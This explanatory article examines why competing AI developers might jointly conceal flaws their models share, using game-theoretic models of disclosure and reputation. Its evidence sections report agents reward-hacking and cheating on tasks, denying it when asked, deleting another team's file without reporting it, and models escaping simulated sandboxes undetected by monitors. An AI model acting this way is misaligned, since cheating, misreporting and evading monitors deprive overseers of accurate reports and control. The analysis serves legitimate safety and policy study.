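# Joint concealment of shared failure modes by competing AI developers

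## Shared failure modes and joint silence

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and carry out tasks. The companies compete for the same customers but build their models in similar ways, so a flaw that one company finds in its own model is often present in its rivals' models too. When several companies have found the same flaw, each must decide whether to disclose it and to whom.

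Joint concealment occurs when companies hide a flaw they share and know about from the public or a regulator. They may have agreed to do so, or, without any agreement, each may find silence the better choice as long as the others are silent. Car makers, drug companies and software vendors have faced versions of this problem for decades. The evidence on AI developers is thinner, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

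### Flaws, incidents and failures in common

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a common form for reporting problems with AI, defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviour that let a system violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. If a coding agent tends to delete files it should leave alone, that tendency is a flaw, and it becomes an incident when the agent deletes a customer's files. Flaws are easier to conceal than incidents, because an incident usually has a victim or a witness outside the company, while a flaw may be known only to the people who tested for it.

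A shared failure mode is a flaw or harmful behaviour that several developers' systems have for the same underlying reason. Because the cause is shared, a company that finds the flaw in its own system also learns something about its rivals' systems, without communicating with them. If two models give bad medical advice for unrelated reasons, a company that discovers the problem in its own model learns little about the other. Longpre and colleagues describe "universal flaws" that affect many systems at once, and note that organisations receiving a report do not pass it on by default, so the person who found the flaw has to report it to each affected company.

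### Why AI systems fail alike

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) names four causes of shared failure modes. Developers train on overlapping data, so their models pick up the same errors and gaps. They use nearly identical architectures (the layout of the neural network). They share recipes for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse. Many also practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, so the new model can inherit the other's weaknesses along with its skills.

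The fourth cause is the easiest to test, because researchers can do the copying themselves. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues counted how many different attacks were needed to get past the safeguards of every model in a group. The count ranges from one, if all the models share a weakness, to the number of models, if they share none. For eight openly available models from five developers, the average was 5.4 attacks. Training all eight on outputs of a single teacher, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, lowered the average to 4.1, and further training on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it to 3.8. In a less varied group of six models, the same two steps lowered the average from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

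Some of this decline probably occurred because further training weakened safeguards in general, since the models also became somewhat easier to break individually. But in a third group, of ten small models, robustness measured model by model fell by 5.3% while the group measure fell by 15%. A company that tests only its own model would miss most of the change. It is uncertain how far the result applies to rival companies' flagship models, because outsiders cannot retrain them.

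### Errors that cross company lines

The evidence for commercial models is mostly correlational. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, which excludes agreement on correct answers. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance when each question has three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

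Sharing a developer explained little of this, adding about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even across companies and architectures. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If that holds generally, frontier developers are the most likely to have failures in common.

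Other measurements point the same way:

- On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These are older models.
- In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would, and a majority vote among five of them captured less than half of the reliability gain that independence would have brought.
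- Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity to exploit. Choosing the five most dissimilar models for a majority vote cut wrong answers from 12.7 to 11.4 per hundred. They suspect convergence in data, architectures and training pipelines, perhaps with some distillation, but offer this as an intuition.

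The models' similarity has limits. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models overlook the same lesser-known brands when recommending products, but differ in which brands they do recommend. More seriously, wrong exam answers are not dangerous behaviours, so correlated errors make shared safety flaws more plausible without showing that any particular one exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that separately developed models "may share vulnerabilities" because they converge.

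Direct evidence on safety goes back to 2023, when Zou and colleagues showed that jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, could transfer from one model to another. Newer evidence covers what models do when nobody is attacking them.

### Cheating: common to nearly all, and very unequal

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. A plausible shared cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that nearly all developers use. It rewards a model for reaching a measured result, so when the measure is imperfect, the model can learn to score well without doing the task.

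In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Another AI system searched the records for violations and may have missed some, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

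The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, all but one cheated, and cheating accounted for 37% of all passes. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure lowered the tendency to cheat from 33% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the harshest wording. The US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs it examined from a cybersecurity benchmark. The 0.3% is a share of logs and the 37% a share of passes, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a widespread failure can look marginal until someone searches for it properly.

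The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, shows that a shared failure, reward hacking, can be much more frequent in some models than in others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The rates below come from the tracker and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

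| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, and Google's own models cover most of that range. Models can therefore share a failure mode but show it at very different rates, which affects which developers have reason to discuss it. OpenAI can talk about cheating agents with little harm to itself, and might even gain by the comparison, while SpaceXAI has an obvious reason to prefer that nobody raises the subject. A low rate on one test also doesn't prove that a model is free of the flaw, since the rate depends heavily on the tasks.

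### Models that are harder to watch

Developers and outside testers find such behaviour largely by monitoring, often by having one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report that AISI published on December 2, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

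The results cover models from more than one company. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, escaped without raising an alarm 32% of the time.

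It is not settled whether all this has a single cause, so declining monitorability is better described as a likely shared failure mode than a proven one. Declining monitorability also makes other shared flaws harder to establish, for the developers as much as for anyone else. The public learned how large DERWENT's weakness is, but AISI did not say which company's model it is.

### Who hears of a flaw, and what kind of silence it is

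Disclosure means telling someone outside the company about a flaw, and its effects depend on who is told. Rivals can check their own systems for it and fix them. A regulator can compare companies and, where it has the power, order changes, and it may keep the information confidential. The public includes customers and independent researchers, but also people who would exploit the flaw. Telling one audience doesn't inform the others, so companies that brief only each other have disclosed the flaw to rivals while concealing it from the public.

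A company may stay silent about a shared failure mode for its own reasons, regardless of what its rivals know or do. In parallel silence, the companies have no agreement, but each stays silent because it benefits from doing so while the others are silent. Companies may also have promised one another not to speak. Parallel silence and agreed silence both count as joint concealment, and they look identical from outside, so telling them apart requires internal documents or a witness.

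Concealment also requires knowledge of the flaw, and it can be unclear what a developer knows. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars who warn that fear of liability can deter a developer from documenting risks, because the record might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that leaves a report unread has not quite concealed a flaw, but the effect on everyone else is much the same.

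A company can withhold dangerous details without concealing a flaw. If a prompt reliably extracts instructions for a chemical weapon, publishing it before a fix exists would help attackers, but the company can still disclose that the flaw exists, how serious it is and which systems have it. It can also agree to an embargo, staying silent for a fixed period to leave time for a repair. The test is roughly whether the withheld information would help an attacker, and whether the silence ends once that danger has passed. Some current practice does badly on this test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of an Anthropic programme that pays outside researchers for finding jailbreaks. The terms forbid researchers to disclose vulnerabilities without consent, "even resolved ones". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such non-disclosure agreements now protect companies' reputations more than they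 protect the public.

Those agreements are between a researcher and one company, not between rival companies. No agreement among AI developers to hide a shared flaw appears to be on the public record. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the parties would have every reason to keep it secret, but any claim of such an agreement is speculation at present. Developers could each stay silent about a shared flaw without agreeing to, so how plausible that is depends on their incentives.

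In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, a company's payoff is everything it cares about in an outcome, such as profit, reputation and fines, put on one scale. An equilibrium, or stable outcome, is a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. A stable outcome can still be worse for every company than some other outcome. If a company would bear an extra loss by being the only one to disclose a shared failure mode, all the companies may stay silent even though they would all prefer that everyone had disclosed it.

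## When staying silent pays for every developer

Suppose two developers, A and B, find that their models share a dangerous flaw, and each knows the other has found it. Each can disclose the flaw publicly or stay silent, and must choose without seeing the other's choice. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the incentives interact and aren't estimates for any real company.

- The common loss is 10. Each company bears it once the flaw is public, because customers buy less or governments make stricter rules.
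- The first-discloser penalty is 6. It falls only on a company that speaks alone.
- The cover-up penalty is 20. A company pays it if outsiders prove that it knew of the flaw and hid it.
- The chance of outside exposure is 0.2. If both companies stay silent, this is the chance that a researcher, journalist or employee reveals both the flaw and the concealment.

### Two stable outcomes

If both companies stay silent, each has a 0.2 chance of losing 30 (the common loss plus the cover-up penalty), so each expects to lose 6. A company that discloses alone loses 10 + 6 = 16. If both disclose, each loses only 10, because neither stands out.

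If a company stays silent after its rival discloses the flaw, it bears the common loss of 10 but gains 3 from customers who leave the rival. People will also look for the same flaw in its model, and they have a one-half chance of proving that it knew, which adds an expected loss of 10. Its total expected loss is 17, so it would rather disclose too and lose 10.

| | B stays silent | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
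| **A stays silent** | A loses 6, B loses 6 | A loses 17, B loses 16 |
| **A discloses** | A loses 16, B loses 17 | A loses 10, B loses 10 |

Joint silence and joint disclosure are both stable. If A expects B to stay silent, disclosing would raise A's loss from 6 to 16. If A expects B to disclose, staying silent would raise it from 10 to 17. The companies prefer joint silence, where each loses 6 instead of 10, and they need no agreement to maintain it.

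The result depends heavily on p, the chance of exposure. Each company loses 30p if both stay silent, and a company that discloses alone loses 16, so joint silence stops being stable once p exceeds 16/30, or about 0.53. If both disclose, each loses 10, which is less than 30p once p exceeds one third. When p is between one third and 0.53, both companies would be better off if both disclosed, but neither will disclose first.

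Much of the first-discloser penalty comes from the time a company spends as the only one with a publicly known flaw, so a quick second disclosure could get the developers out of this trap. If B can see A's disclosure and follow within days, A may lose little more than 10. The chance of exposure above which disclosing is better than silence would then be nearer to one third.

This is a coordination game, because A's best choice depends on B's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has one choice that is best whatever the other does, and both end up worse off for making it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the same set-up can produce either game. In its model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated AI development. If the expected gain from racing ahead exceeds the shared harm from the added risk, accelerating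 is always best, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller than the harm, joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable, and the countries are in a coordination game.

The disclosure game can change in a similar way. Suppose that outsiders have less than a 0.15 chance of proving that a silent company knew of the flaw after its rival disclosed it. The expected cover-up penalty is then below 3, less than the business the company gains by staying silent. At exposure chances below 0.53, each company then does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, and between one third and 0.53 the companies are in a true prisoner's dilemma. The companies' choices therefore depend heavily on whether a rival's disclosure leads anyone to examine those that said nothing.

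The table doesn't include the public's losses. If concealment caused 100 in expected harm to users and bystanders, none of the companies' numbers would change, except where courts or regulators made the companies pay. The outcome the companies prefer can therefore be the worst one overall. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect a wide gap between the harm AI causes and the share its developers bear, because much of the harm falls on third parties. For instance, a biased tool for assessing defendants harms the defendants, not the court system that bought it.

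The game also takes the flaw as given, although competition affects how many flaws reach the market. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) analyse when rival companies deploy AI whose safety is uncertain, and find that a race to deploy too early becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more correlated. If they are right, developers whose similar technologies give them the same flaws also have less time to find those flaws before release.

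### Why one company's flaw costs its rivals

In this model, the more a piece of news would hurt the whole industry, the less likely companies are to disclose it, provided the cover-up penalty is larger than the first-discloser penalty. If the common loss were 30 instead of 10, a lone discloser would lose 36 and an exposed company 50, so companies would stay silent until the chance of exposure passed 0.72.

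*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) offers an economic explanation for such common losses. It starts from the observation that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders see its members' individual records imperfectly. Buyers who saw those records perfectly would judge each member alone, but no member would have a reason to protect the group's name if buyers saw no records at all.

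In Tirole's model, buyers decide whether to trust a supplier with valuable work or give it less valuable work that cheating would damage less. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it benefits them. Two outcomes can be stable. If buyers generally trust the group, the opportunists keep their records clean to stay trusted. If buyers suspect everyone, a clean record brings little benefit, so the opportunists cheat and the suspicion turns out to be correct. Under some conditions, a single period of widespread cheating leaves a group permanently distrusted, even after the original cheaters have gone, and a brief crackdown doesn't restore trust.

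Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, extend Tirole's idea from officials and workers to whole industries, whose members share what they call a "reputation commons". They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants between 1980 and 2000 and measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations changed over the next five days. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, an average accident cost these other companies about 0.3% of their share value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and after the industry's Responsible Care programme of safety codes and public outreach took effect in 1989, it became negligible.

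This is good evidence that investors hold one company's failure against its rivals, and that a disaster can make them do so more. But the accidents had already injured or killed someone, so they are weaker evidence of how investors would react to a flaw that a company reported voluntarily. Responsible Care is also an awkward precedent, because earlier studies found that its members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Barnett and King suspect that it reduced the industry's common loss through communication, which they did not measure directly. An industry may be able to reduce that loss by reassuring people, without becoming much safer.

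One AI's misconduct can make people think worse of AIs in general, according to two experiments with about 1,400 participants in total in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). In the first, participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. They thought worse of chatbots in general when the assistant was a chatbot, by about as much as they thought worse of human assistants when it was a human. In the second, the assistant had a name, and participants rated all AIs or all humans. The misconduct still lowered ratings of AIs, but no longer lowered ratings of humans. These ratings of invented stories support the idea that AI developers share the loss from one AI's misconduct, but they don't show how many customers a real company would lose.

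AI companies warn their investors of such losses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures about AI, quotes Microsoft's 2018 annual report, which warned that controversial data practices "by Microsoft or others" could impair the acceptance of AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the risks it listed included a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even if Anthropic's own models did not cause the harm. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings show that they consider a shared loss possible but give little indication of its size.

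*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that less careful companies benefit from their rivals' higher standards because customers can observe the reputation of an industry or a company more easily than the quality of a single product. Published comparisons of models, such as Gray Swan's comparison of their cheating rates, weaken this effect by letting customers tell the companies apart.

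### A flaw that only one company has

If only A's model has the flaw, B bears no common loss when the flaw becomes public, and it may win some of A's customers. B therefore has a reason to look for flaws in A's model and publicise what it finds. Suppose B has a 0.5 chance of finding and exposing this flaw, independent of the 0.2 chance that an outsider does. The total chance of exposure is then 0.6, above the 0.53 threshold. If A's other numbers are unchanged, it does better by disclosing the flaw than by staying silent.

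Competition checks flaws unique to one developer's model but largely fails to check flaws that rival models share, because a developer that exposes a shared flaw prompts people to ask whether its own model has it.

Whether a failure is private to one developer or shared can be contested, as a dispute in June 2026 shows. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts media reports that Amazon researchers got Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, though by some accounts it told Anthropic first. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information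 without any jailbreak.

Anthropic was in effect arguing that the flaw, if it was one, was shared. If so, Amazon's move is hard to explain with the simple game, in which rivals keep quiet about shared flaws. Amazon may have had less to lose. It sells other companies' models through its cloud service, and an analyst quoted by Roytburg said it was losing the frontier race and would not suffer much if the leader stumbled. But it had also invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's researchers may simply have been alarmed. The case shows that a company can expose a rival's flaw even when others may have the same one, and that the consequences can then fall on a single developer.

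### More companies, more leaks

A leak is more likely when more companies know of the flaw. Suppose each company that knows has a 0.1 chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With two companies, the chance of at least one leak is 0.19, close to the 0.2 in the original example. With four it is 0.34, so the companies would slightly prefer to disclose together, although none would disclose first. Silence stops being stable once the chance passes 0.53, which happens between seven companies (0.52) and eight (0.57).

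The exact number means little because it is very sensitive to the leak rate. If each company had a 0.05 chance of leaking, silence would break down once there were 15 companies. At 0.2, it would break down with four. Keeping the secret for longer has the same effect as adding companies. If each company had a 0.1 chance of leaking per year, two companies keeping a secret for four years would run the same total risk as eight companies keeping it for one.

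The weakest assumption here is that each developer's chance of leaking is independent of the others'. If several developers learned of the flaw from the same outside testers, the most likely source of a leak is someone at the testing firm, and each additional developer adds little risk. The penalty for disclosing first may also grow with the size of the group, since a lone discloser's customers have more silent rivals to choose from. Other things being equal, large groups should find concealment harder, but the number of companies that know is not enough reason to count on a leak.

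### When the companies differ

So far A and B have been identical, but real developers differ. One company with unusual reasons to disclose is enough to end the silence, because in this game the other would then prefer to disclose too.

A company that has found a fix is an obvious candidate to disclose first. Suppose that the fix lowers A's common loss from 10 to 4 and removes its first-discloser penalty, because A can present the problem and the solution together. A now loses only 4 by disclosing alone. But the fix also lowers A's expected loss from silence from 6 to 4.8, since A has less to lose if the story comes out later. A therefore discloses, but by a margin of only 0.8. If even 1 of the first-discloser penalty remained, A would do better to repair its own model quietly, and B's users would stay exposed.

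A developer whose model is less affected than a rival's may still lose more by disclosing the flaw than by staying silent. Suppose A's model shows the flaw so rarely that its common loss is 2, and that disclosing would win it 3 in business from B. If A still bears the full first-discloser penalty, it loses 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 by disclosing, against 4.4 by staying silent. Disclosure would become the better choice if A gained 4 in business. In the case of reward hacking, OpenAI, with its low cheating rates, would gain that much only if customers remembered how it compared with its rivals and not just that it had admitted the problem.

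Some companies also market themselves as candid. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand. To outweigh the loss from speaking alone, a reputation for honesty would have to bring in more than 10, the size of the whole common loss. Rivals can try to reduce that gain by questioning the company's motive. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". That warning concerned a dangerous capability, not a shared failure mode, but a company that disclosed a shared flaw could expect the same reply.

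The remaining case is a company that would suffer from the accident itself. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety institute said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted by Barnett and King). In Ding's model, an AI developer that finds evidence of a hazard can warn the public, which lets outsiders take protective measures but may also prompt a rival to speed up its research. The developer's own gain from warning is the fall in the chance of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do to it, plus any outside reward. Universal silence is possible only if that gain is no larger than the harm a faster rival would do to a developer without a big lead.

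The same reasoning applies to the example with A and B. If disclosure cut the chance of an accident by 0.05, the accident would have to cost A more than 200 before A would disclose alone. That is twenty times the common loss, and bankruptcy may limit how much a company can lose. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe may give too little weight to preventing one. Self-interest is therefore a poor safeguard against the largest accidents unless the company expects to bear their full cost.

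### Retaliation

A company with a reason to disclose a shared failure mode might still stay silent if its rivals could punish it later. Developers deal with one another year after year, so rivals could retaliate by publicising the company's private flaws or shutting it out of joint work. Whether AI developers would do this is a guess, but the conditions under which the threat would work are fairly clear.

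Let t be the one-off gain from speaking, k the yearly cost of retaliation, and δ the weight a company gives to next year's money relative to this year's. If the retaliation starts next year and never ends, its total cost today is δk + δ²k + δ³k + … = δk/(1 − δ). The company stays silent if t is no larger than this sum.

Suppose A would earn 14 from a reputation for candour. Speaking alone would then cost it 2 instead of 16, while silence would cost 6, so t is 4. If retaliation costs A 1 a year, it stays silent only if δ is at least 0.8. A small yearly punishment can therefore outweigh a gain four times as large if the company is patient and the rivalry lasts.

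Neither condition is certain in AI. If A values next year's money at 0.95 of this year's, but sees a one-in-five chance each year that the rivalry will end, δ is effectively 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and A speaks. The rivalry might end because one company pulls far ahead, or because A runs out of money. Abraham and colleagues model two countries in a game that ends with a breakthrough in AI, and find that cooperation is easier to sustain when the breakthrough is less likely to come soon. If the players know in advance which round will be the last, the threat of punishment can fail altogether. It can't deter anyone in the final round, so it can't deter anyone in the round before, and so on back to the start.

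Rivals must also know whom to punish, and an anonymous leak leaves them guessing. Retaliation also hurts the companies that carry it out. They would have little reason to retaliate if the chance of exposure were above one third, because they too would be better off with the flaw made public. Retaliation is most plausible when every company except the one that wants to speak still loses little by staying silent.

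### How much trust disclosure needs

A company rarely knows what its rival will do, so its choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to its rival disclosing. In the original game, a company that discloses loses 10 if its rival also discloses and 16 if it doesn't. A company that stays silent loses 17 if its rival discloses and 6 if it doesn't. Disclosing has the lower expected loss only if q is above 10/17, or about 0.59.

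Askell and colleagues use this kind of calculation to explain when AI companies will cooperate on responsible development. They identify five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, the belief that others will cooperate too, and the other four concern the value of each outcome. Their paper is about investment in safety, but the same factors apply if "cooperating" means disclosing. In this example, a change of 3 in any one of the four losses lowers the required trust from 0.59 to 0.50.

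| Factor | Meaning in the disclosure game | Change that lowers the required trust to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival will probably disclose too | None: this is q itself |
| Shared upside | Disclosing together is not very costly | Each loses 7 instead of 10 |
| Low exposure | Disclosing alone is not very costly | The lone discloser loses 13 instead of 16 |
| Low advantage | Staying silent after a rival speaks brings little gain | The silent company loses 20 instead of 17 |
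| Shared downside | Joint silence is costly | Each loses 9 instead of 6 |

Because this is a coordination game, trust alone can be enough for two developers to disclose. If each became convinced the other was about to disclose, both would do so, with no new law or penalty. In the Stag Hunt, also a coordination game, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and each is tempted to settle for a hare. Askell and colleagues point out that any change to payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt, but the reverse isn't always true.

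Trust between developers can also harm the public. Askell and colleagues focus on cases where cooperation leaves the companies better off, and when the chance of exposure is 0.2, the companies are better off staying silent. A company that trusts its rivals to say nothing has less reason to speak. Askell and colleagues also note that the public sometimes gains when companies fail to cooperate, as in a price war, and that antitrust law exists partly to preserve that competition. Closer ties between developers could therefore support joint disclosure or joint concealment, depending on what they trust one another to do.

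A developer also needs less confidence in its rival to stay silent than to disclose. It will stay silent if it sees more than a 0.41 chance that its rival will do the same, but it will disclose only if it sees more than a 0.59 chance that its rival will disclose too. A developer that thinks both equally likely expects to lose 11.5 by staying silent and 13 by disclosing, so it stays silent. This calculation assumes that customers infer nothing from silence. If they took it as a sign of bad news, the expected loss from staying silent would be larger.

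## What customers and rivals learn from silence and from warnings

Economists have argued since around 1980 that customers should treat a company's silence as bad news, and that if they do, companies will have to reveal what they know. The argument works well for facts such as the weight of a diamond, but much less well for a flaw that every company in an industry has. A company that warns the public about a hazard may also show rivals how far its research has advanced, which gives it another reason to keep quiet.

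### Why buyers might treat silence as bad news

Suppose three companies sell AI models with safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which company has which, and they pay each company a price equal to the score they expect its model to have. A company can prove its score at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie.

If all three stay silent, customers expect each to have the average score, 60. The company with 90 therefore gains 30 by revealing its score. Customers then know that the two silent companies average 45, so the company with 60 also gains by revealing its score. After that, customers know that the last company's score is 30, even if it stays silent.

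Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it can happen even without competitors. In its example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If a box has no label, the buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a label promising at least six apples means exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth.

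Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may hide any of them but can't misreport them. If buyers draw sensible conclusions from whatever he reports, he ends up revealing everything that matters to their decision. Milgrom points out that the proof needs a strong condition, that buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something. In effect, they must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI developer's customers have no obvious way to verify such a statement.

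Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman can then report only his most favourable results, and buyers conclude only that the missing results are no better than the worst one he reported. A developer that has run 50 safety tests could publish the best ten, and readers could not tell whether the other 40 results were mediocre or disastrous.

The results also concern facts that a third party can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to verify, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. A public test score is like the weight. A claim that a model has no dangerous behaviour is closer to the promise, because tests can find a flaw but can't show that none exists.

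Grossman proposes warranties for qualities that nobody can verify. A car buyer can't judge how well a manufacturer built the engine but will notice if it breaks down, so buyers have reason to be suspicious of a manufacturer that refuses to cover breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay if its agent deleted a customer's files. This would work only for harms that customers can notice and trace to the model, so it wouldn't help when an agent cheats on a task and reports success.

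### Why a shared flaw can stop the process

Now suppose that all three companies have the same hidden flaw, which lowers every model's true score to 30, while customers still expect 60. A company that reveals the flaw halves the price it can charge. No company has a better score to reveal, so the unravelling never starts and all three stay silent.

The lack of a better rival doesn't fully explain why the flaw stays hidden, because Grossman's monopolist has no rival either. The buyer still distrusts the unlabelled box, because it could have held apples and a seller with apples would have said so. Similarly, if customers knew that models might have this flaw, and that a company without it could prove as much, they would infer from the silence of all three companies that all three models had it. A shared flaw stays hidden when customers don't know to ask about it, or when no company could prove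 that its model is free of it.

Both conditions plausibly hold for AI. Few customers would think to ask whether an agent might delete another team's files and omit this from its report, as one did in Gray Swan's tests. A developer whose agent had never done this could not easily prove that it never would.

Once an outside test makes the flaw public, differences between the models can restart the unravelling, even though no developer would have restarted it alone. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Announcing that rate would hurt OpenAI with customers who assume that agents never cheat, but help it with customers who know that some rival models cheat in more than half of runs. Once OpenAI publishes, the developer with the next-lowest rate has a reason to publish too, and so on down the list.

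### Costs, doubts and trusting readers

Unravelling can also stop when disclosure is costly, either because proving a claim is expensive or because competitors and regulators can use the information to harm the company. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that with a fixed cost, only companies whose news is good enough will disclose it. The main consequence, as Richardson (2001) summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, is that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be.

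Suppose that, in the original example with scores of 90, 60 and 30, a company loses 20 by revealing its score. The best company still reveals its score, because it keeps 70, which is more than the 60 it gets if everyone is silent. Customers then value the silent companies at 45, the average of the two remaining scores. The middle company would keep only 40 by revealing its score, so it stays silent and the process stops with two companies undisclosed. The first-discloser penalty is a loss of this kind.

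But a disclosure cost doesn't guarantee silence. If customers expected the middle company to speak, they would take silence as proof of a score of 30, so the middle company would rather speak and keep 40. Both outcomes are stable, and customers' expectations determine which one occurs. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu prove more generally in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that companies may disclose everything even when disclosure has a cost, especially when very bad outcomes are common.

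*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that a higher cost of disclosure can even go together with more disclosure when readers interpret disclosures imperfectly. A company with mediocre news gains by disclosing because readers partly mistake it for one of the better companies that have also disclosed, while silence would place it among the worst. This happens only in markets where most companies already disclose, which is hard to reconcile with an industry hiding a shared flaw. Still, the two papers make it risky to infer from high costs alone that companies will stay silent.

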